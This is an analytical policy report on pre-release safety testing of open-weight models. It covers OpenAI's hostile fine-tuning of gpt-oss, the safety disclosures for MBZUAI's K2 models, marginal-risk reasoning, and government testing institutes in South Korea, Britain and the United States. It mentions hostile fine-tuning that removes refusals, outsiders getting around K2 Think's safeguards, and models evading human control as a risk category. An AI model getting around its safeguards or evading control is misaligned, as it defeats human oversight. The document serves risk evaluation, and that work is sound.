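### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight large language model since 2019, after testing versions it had fine-tuned for harmful purposes. Such a test measures how much the model can do when it does not refuse requests.

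*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested models on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, which a novice cannot easily learn from a textbook. The gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models that anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

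OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights could add some biological capability beyond what was already available. It released them anyway because even the versions adapted for misuse stayed below its threshold for high capability. Someone who considers any added biological risk unacceptable would disagree with that decision, but OpenAI had measured the risk and compared it with its threshold and with other models before the release.

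The table compares the documents. The entry for gpt-oss is based on accounts by Zhang and by Bengio and colleagues, with a dash for any point that neither covers.

| Document | Content-safety tests | Dangerous-capability tests | Hostile fine-tuning | Outside safety testers | Rule for withholding weights | Safety results and the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, model card | Yes, four scores | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Date of card unclear, but the paper came out in the month of release |
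| K2-V2, technical report | Yes, 72 datasets | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Report from the month of release, later revised |
| K2 Think V2, model card | Yes, four scores | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found, despite a "Critical" rating | Tested before release, according to MBZUAI |
| K2-Horizon, two September cards | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | No results at release |
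| K2-Horizon, November report | Yes, 88 chat and 311 agent tasks | Not found, and biological risks out of scope | Not found | Not found | Not found | Published 74 days after release, date of tests unknown |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | Yes, including biology | Yes | – | A capability threshold | Tested before release |

In a year, IFM's safety testing grew from four summary scores to nearly 400 chat and agent tasks. Over roughly the same period, its flagship's AAII score rose from about 17 to 47. This counts against the third link, because if the pursuit of rank crowded out safety testing in general, the lab should have tested less as a high place came within reach. Criticism of the first K2 Think may have prompted the increase, however. All of the growth was in tests of behaviour, and the documents still contain no dangerous-capability test, even though the lab's models became much more capable.

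### The marginal-risk defence

A developer can defend doing little safety testing by pointing to the models people can already download. If a better model is freely available, an attacker will use that one, so releasing a weaker model doesn't change what the attacker can do. Testing the weaker model for its help with weapons would then waste money. This argument justified doing little testing on most state-backed models in the past, whether or not their developers relied on it.

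The argument needs some care about what "better" means. Let $k_j$ be the new model's ability at task $j$, and $b_j$ the ability of the best model that people can already download. What the release adds at that task is

$$\max(0,\; k_j - b_j).$$

A model that is worse than its rivals on average can still add risk if it is the best available at even one dangerous task. An overall index score cannot rule this out.

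IFM's own September comparison, a rough guide to how K2-Horizon stood, set the largest model against four open-weight rivals: Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2. At least one rival did better in 16 of the 18 rows, so by this measure the release did not improve on what open-weight models could already do there. K2-Horizon led in the other two, scoring 65.3 against the best rival's 59.9 on Toolathlon Verified, a test of working with software tools, and 48.4 against 46.4 on a test of understanding large bodies of code without internet access.

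None of these tests measures harm, and IFM left Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro out of the comparison, so the two small leads might disappear in a fuller one. On the whole, the figures support the defence for the largest model, but now only narrowly. A developer whose model scored 17 on the AAII could reasonably assume that it added nothing, but one whose model scored 47 needs to check, because the leading open-weight models had scored in the mid-forties during the summer. The defence is stronger for the three teams that remain in South Korea's contest, whose models scored at least ten points lower.

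The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model might add more to what some attackers can do than the 375-billion-parameter flagship would. Zhang argues that developers should specify which attackers they have in mind before they test, including their money, skill and equipment. Running the flagship takes a server with eight expensive processors, so an attacker who wants to work privately on a laptop has to choose among small models. IFM's lead was much larger among small models than at the flagship's size. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while the best of the small rivals on the card scored 50.8.

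A 7-billion-parameter model is still weak compared with the leaders, and anyone with a little money can rent a server and run a stronger one, so some readers may consider the concern minor. But renting costs money and leaves records, and the defence is about what each attacker could otherwise have used.

Two further difficulties apply to the defence however strong the model is. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5 percent over the level left by the one before, the total rises by

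$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%,$$

although every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. The baseline also rises with each release, which makes the next one easier to justify.

The second difficulty is that the defence depends on a measurement. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 because it had run the same biology test on all of them. A lab that has never run such a test on its own model can only guess $k_j$ from the model's general ability. If every lab excuses itself by pointing to its rivals, there may be no measured baseline either. Zhang notes that agreed baselines are hard to establish. The defence is therefore a good reason to replace a long investigation with a short comparative test, but not to skip testing altogether.

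### Staff and expertise

A lab may also leave out dangerous-capability tests because it has nobody who can run them. Zhang describes three main methods. Automated tests are the cheapest, but someone has to write questions that reveal a real danger. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In uplift trials, people attempt a task with and without the model, to measure how much it helps. Each method requires knowledge of biology or cyberattacks that a team of language-model engineers may well lack.

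Even well-staffed companies struggle to determine whether a model could help develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes do so. A university lab might reasonably doubt that it could settle the question.

The K2-Horizon report gives this explanation some support. Its contributor list has headings such as training data, infrastructure, evaluation and inference, but none for safety. Of the 20 people listed under evaluation, 13 also appear under another heading. Many of the people who could have run more safety tests were therefore also building the models or running the capability tests. This suggests that safety testing and capability work compete for staff at IFM, which the incentive model requires for crowding out.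 However, the list doesn't show how people divided their time or that anyone dropped a planned test.

A lack of computing power is a much less convincing explanation. IFM trained five specialised versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from automatic scores, and then merged them to build its largest model. That stage took 4.7 days. Hostile fine-tuning uses much the same methods, so the lab could probably have made a harmful test version within days on machines it already had, though it would have needed a specialist to choose the training material and judge the results.

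IFM could also have given outside auditors full access to the model before release, which Bengio and colleagues mention as one way to find faults in time. It had some experience with outside testers, since Artificial Analysis published K2-Horizon's score on launch day and must have had access beforehand. No document mentions a similar arrangement for safety. This difference is the best sign in the K2 record that IFM gave more attention to rank than to safety. But it could also have arisen because Artificial Analysis has a standard service for testing new models, while a lab that wants a biology test has to find specialists, agree on terms and protect dangerous results.

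Lack of expertise is a different explanation from crowding out. If IFM had nobody to run a biology test, it would have left the test out with or without a leaderboard. But a lab and its funder decide whom to hire, so the leaderboard may still explain why IFM had nobody to run the test. Written job plans or budgets could show whether they considered hiring safety staff and chose more engineers instead to raise the score.

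### State-backed and private labs

In these documents, IFM, the state-backed lab, disclosed less about dangerous capabilities than OpenAI, the private one. OpenAI tested a hostile version of its model before release and compared the result with a threshold, while IFM published nothing similar for any of its four releases. IFM did disclose a good deal about its models' behaviour. It reported that K2-Horizon helped with 106 of 254 malicious tasks, and it published a comparison in which a rival did better.

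The contrast cannot show that state backing made the difference, because OpenAI is far larger than IFM, has sold closed models for years, and already had a safety framework and the staff to apply it. A better comparison would be between IFM and a private developer of similar size that releases its weights. Private companies also differ from one another. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but a framework does not guarantee published results, as Llama 4 showed.

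IFM's tests show how the Chinese models Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 behave, but they don't show what their developers tested before releasing them. The state-backed model ranked between the private models in chat and slightly behind them as an agent.

The four K2 releases are too few to show how often state-backed labs publish dangerous-capability tests. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all releases by these labs come with a published test, and the four K2 releases are a random sample. The chance of finding no test among them is $(1-p)^4$, which stays above 5 percent until $p$ reaches about 0.53. Finding no tests among the four is therefore compatible with half of all state-backed releases having one. The uncertainty is larger still because one lab made all four, so they are not a random sample.

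## Safety tests by governments and outside researchers

The K2 safety results all came from the lab that built the models. Outside testers have less reason to make a model look safer than it is, but their tests come too late to stop a release if the weights are already public.

South Korea has had a government body for such work, the AI Safety Institute, since November 2024. In August 2026 the science ministry said the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none before release. According to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*, the country had no legal or institutional channel for receiving and inspecting models before release. The ministry did not answer when asked whether it would introduce one.

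### The 42 evaluations

The institute published its list of 42 models in May 2026. ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026) reports that the list covered tests from January 2025 to April 2026 and named the models and the subjects tested, but gave almost no results. The exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that one version, Kanana Essence 1.5, scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. Both rivals dated from 2024, so they were a fairly low bar. Kakao was not one of the teams in the state's contest, so the published result does not cover the models the government was paying for.

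The ministry defended its record by saying that governments very rarely publish safety tests of commercial models. By its count, Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the European Union, Canada, France and Australia never had. The count depends on what qualifies, since Money Today also mentions a British report on an OpenAI model. More importantly, the defence doesn't address the criticism, which was about timing. A government can test a model before release without publishing the result, and the test still protects the public if the lab acts on it.

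Some people in the Korean industry told ZDNet Korea they suspect the full results were withheld because publishing them would have exposed the gap between the contest's models and those of large foreign companies. If they are right, concern for national prestige suppressed safety results without preventing the tests, which would be a failure of openness rather than crowding out. However, companies' ordinary wish for confidentiality would explain the secrecy equally well.

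The institute has since become more open. In June it published detailed figures from a test, run jointly with Singapore, of how AI agents leak sensitive data, although it identified the models only as A, B and C. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much of future evaluations as possible unless the company objected.

### Models the ministry already had

When the ministry made its statement in August, it was about to score four models competing for public computing power, and safety was a small part of one 15-point block. The ministry did not need a new law to obtain the models. *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주…'산업 활용성'에 총력* (서, 2026) reports that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had submitted theirs by 14 July and that Motif planned to follow by the end of the month. *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나* (안, 2026) says the ministry had also recruited 200 citizens, chosen to match the population by age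 and sex, to try the models from 8 to 11 August.

A ministry that lends a company hundreds of processors can require a safety test before the upload as a condition of the loan. The missing legal channel is therefore a good explanation for the lack of early tests on foreign or purely commercial models, but a weak one for the four contest models.

It is unclear whether anyone tested those four in time. Kim told 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that the institute had carried out the contest's safety evaluation, but the interview does not give a date. The list of 42 stopped in April, before the teams had finished their second-round models, so it does not show whether those models were tested. The institute could have tested some of them in July, while the weights were still private.

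The ministry's statement that no pre-release evaluation had taken place suggests otherwise. But Money Today uses "pre-release evaluation" for tests in which a company gives the government early access to a model so that it can check the model's hacking ability, so a July test of whether the models refused harmful requests in Korean might not have counted. Dated test records for the four models would show which account is right.

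### Six evaluators and no right of access

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korea AI Safety Institute's task under the law as researching and analyzing safety risks. The institute's own *AI Safety Assessment* lists its main duties as classifying risks, developing frameworks, evaluating models and building evaluation tools. Its examples of serious risks include models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human control. These are the right subjects for a dangerous-capability test, but the description includes no right to demand access to a model or power to delay its release.

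Kim confirmed both limits in November 2026. He said that the institute provides evidence, while companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its dangerous functions. He also said that access to unreleased models was still a problem, because companies do not grant it just because the institute wants to run tests. Solving it would take diplomacy and regulation as well as better testing skills, he said. The institute had signed an agreement with OpenAI in June, and the ministry had signed others with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These agreements cover test methods, Korean-language evaluation and shared work on cyber threats, but they had evidently not solved the access problem.

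The institute is also small. The lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained figures that 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, compares with those of other countries:

| Country | Staff | Budget for 2026 (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | about 23.2 |
| Japan | 31, with 60 planned by the end of the year | more than 80 |
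| Britain | about 200, over 100 of them technical | about 121.6 |

The Korean evaluators have five GPU servers, two of them rented. Lee's office considers that too few to properly test the very largest models, or to test models with their safeguards removed. The inability to test without safeguards matters most for open-weight models. The government budgeted 120 billion won to rent processors for the three teams left in the contest, more than 13 times the institute's whole budget.

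Money is only part of the explanation, though. The American budget is only about 2.6 times the Korean one, yet the United States tests models before release and South Korea does not. The American centre has an advantage because most of the leading developers are in the United States and have agreed to cooperate.

South Korea cannot simply rely on American or British safety test results, even where they exist. Kim pointed out that a model can perform differently on a safety test in Korean than in English. The same would apply to a model built for Arabic or Hindi speakers, so the governments that fund such models may have to arrange their own tests.

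### Early access in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute receives new models from large companies before release. It tests whether they can help with cyberattacks, whether they provide dangerous biological or chemical information, and whether users can get round their safeguards, as 김 reported in October 2026. At the time, British researchers were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models.

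Money Today describes one early test, on a model from OpenAI. The institute gave the model a simulated company network on which a full attack had 32 stages and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Even the low end would concern a company if an attacker could try repeatedly.

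In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, runs early tests with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart in May 2026. All five are private companies that keep their leading models closed, so these arrangements cover none of the state-backed labs discussed above.

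On 4 August 2026 the White House discussed a more formal testing system with executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. Under the proposal, if a closed model posed a significant national security risk, the company would give government testers up to 30 days to measure how well it could carry out cyberattacks. The participants also discussed exempting open-weight models such as Meta's Llama.

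The American system was still a proposal when Money Today introduced it as compulsory. Two months later, 김 still described early testing as a matter of companies' cooperation and agreements with the two institutes.

### Leaving open weights out

Leaving open-weight models out of safety tests would exempt the releases that nobody can reverse. Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised limits on releasing powerful open weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for imposing them. Governments have mostly required only transparency.

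Exempting open-weight models is still defensible. The best ones were well behind the best closed models that summer, so their marginal risk was usually lower. Many come from foreign developers, to whom an American rule might not apply. Testers can also download and examine a published model without an agreement with its developer.

An exemption would also give a lab that competes for rank one more reason to release the weights if it is undecided between a closed and an open release. In the earlier example, first place lost one unit of value each week, so a closed developer would lose a little over 4 of its 10 units during a 30-day wait. An exempt lab could publish at once and avoid that loss.

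Early access can protect people in another way, by giving defenders time to prepare. Commey models a release in which selected defenders receive the model first and the public receives it after a time $\tau$. The defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they have their protection in place before that date, and before skilled attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere. If defenders finish at a constant rate $\mu$ and attackers find a substitute at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of this is

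$$\int_0^\tau \mu e^{-(\mu+\lambda)t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

Commey's baseline for $\lambda$ is 0.95 a year, so attackers need slightly more than a year on average. If defenders need three months on average ($\mu$ = 4 a year), a 30-day window succeeds with a probability of 27 percent. If defenders need one month, the probability is 61 percent. Thirty days may be long enough to measure a model's hacking ability, but it is probably too short for most organisations to act on the result.

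In October 2026 Britain's institute, AISI, reported on a safeguard for open-weight protein models, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training. It found the method effective, but the protection might not last if someone fine-tunes the model afterwards. Such research can help every developer that publishes weights, including those that would never submit a model for inspection, but it does not check any particular model before release.

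### CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI, a private Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI evaluated the model that month and published its findings on 12 December, 36 days after the release. It ran eight capability tests in four fields (cyberattacks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics) and compared the results with those of other Chinese and American models. The table shows the results of five of these tests.

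| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking (%) | Best of the other open-weight models (%) | Best closed American model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacks on flawed web applications) | 50.5 | 42.2 (gpt-oss) | 66.7 (Opus 4) |
| Cybench (exercises from hacking competitions) | 40.0 | 49.5 (gpt-oss) | 73.5 (GPT-5) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 56.2 | 54.8 (DeepSeek V3.1) | 66.7 (Opus 4) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 83.8 | 81.3 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 86.9 (GPT-5) |
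| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1 | 87.6 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 91.8 (GPT-5) |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat the other open-weight models in seven of the eight tests. CAISI concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but still behind the leading American ones.

CAISI tested the new model alongside models that people could already download, so its figures allow a rough calculation of marginal risk. The release added $50.5 - 42.2 = 8.3$ points to what open-weight models could do on CVE-Bench, but nothing on Cybench, where gpt-oss was already better. A judgement about whether the release made attackers stronger can therefore depend heavily on which hacking test is used.

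CAISI reported no tests of biological or chemical misuse, of the model's safeguards, or of a version fine-tuned for harm. If the model refused some hacking tasks, its scores would understate what an attacker could do with it after removing the refusals.

It did measure political censorship, and found that the model followed Chinese government talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese but 7 percent in English. It also found that, a month after release, people had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking from Hugging Face about a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 over the same period, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. Download figures help in judging risk, because a model that few people run can do less harm, at least through careless use.

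The choice of measures suggests that the American government partly wanted to compare Chinese developers with American ones. Safety institutes, like leaderboards, can evidently produce national rankings. The evaluation is still more useful than a leaderboard rank for judging risk, because it reports hacking ability separately.

In July 2026, CAISI ran a broader set of tests on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to 김. It tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, whether it posed biological risks, and whether users could bypass its safeguards. This filled the two largest gaps in the Kimi evaluation, although people could already download GLM-5.2.

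### Outside tests of state-backed models

No government institute appears to have published a comparable evaluation of Falcon, K2, Apertus or Sarvam's models. The simplest explanation is that an institute with 34 staff has to choose which models to test, and until 2026 most of these were too weak to be a priority. The case for testing K2 Horizon is stronger, since it scored about as well on the AAII as the leading open-weight models had that summer. A CAISI-style comparison of its hacking ability would answer a question that MBZUAI's own tests left open.

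Private researchers have been quicker than governments. Soon after MBZUAI launched K2 Think in September 2025, outside researchers found a way round its safeguards. MBZUAI published much broader safety tests with its next models, though it did not present them as a response to the incident.

The failure is weak evidence that the pursuit of leaderboard prestige crowded out safety testing. K2 Think's model card reported a mediocre score for resisting jailbreaks. Unless the lab added that score after the launch, it had tested for this weakness and knew that some attacks would work. The failure is better evidence that such testing can be quick and inexpensive, since outsiders found a serious fault soon after the launch. A lab could invite a few of them to spend a week on the model before the upload, which would cost little money and delay the release only briefly.

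### Missing institutions and pressure for rank

It is tempting to read the absence of official tests as a sign that governments want a high rank more than they want safe models. Where no channel for early testing exists, the absence cannot support that reading. The government will have run no pre-release test whether or not it cares about rank, so both hypotheses predict the observation equally well:

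$$\frac{P(\text{no test}\mid\text{pressure for rank})}{P(\text{no test}\mid\text{no pressure})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the observation should not change anyone's opinion in either direction.

The timing in South Korea also supports the institutional explanation. The institute opened without any right of access seven months before the ministry called for contest entries, and more than a year before the ministry added a leaderboard to the scoring. Pressure to rank highly could still explain why the government did not later grant that right and why it spent so much more on processors than on evaluators. But a government that wanted useful domestic models and did not care about leaderboards might have divided the money the same way. Budget papers showing how officials chose between more evaluators and more processors would be better evidence than the spending totals.

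Competition alone does not prevent early testing. American companies compete for first place more intensely than any state-backed lab, yet five of them give CAISI early access. They may do so because they are rich enough to absorb the cost, or because they expect compulsory rules if they refuse. Britain's position is easier because it mostly tests foreign companies' models and loses no national prestige if one of them is released late or looks bad. South Korea's science ministry is responsible for both the contest and the safety institute, which is part of a state research body under the ministry. Lee has proposed giving the institute legal independence and control of its own budget and staff.

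The contest's final round will be a fairer test of the government's priorities. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. It will presumably have their models before it decides, as it did in July, and it has known since at least August that critics object to the lack of early testing. If it requires a dangerous-capability test before either team publishes its weights, the earlier omission will look like the result of an immature system. If it again scores the models and lets the teams publish untested weights, the lack of a legal channel will no longer be much of an excuse for skipping the test.
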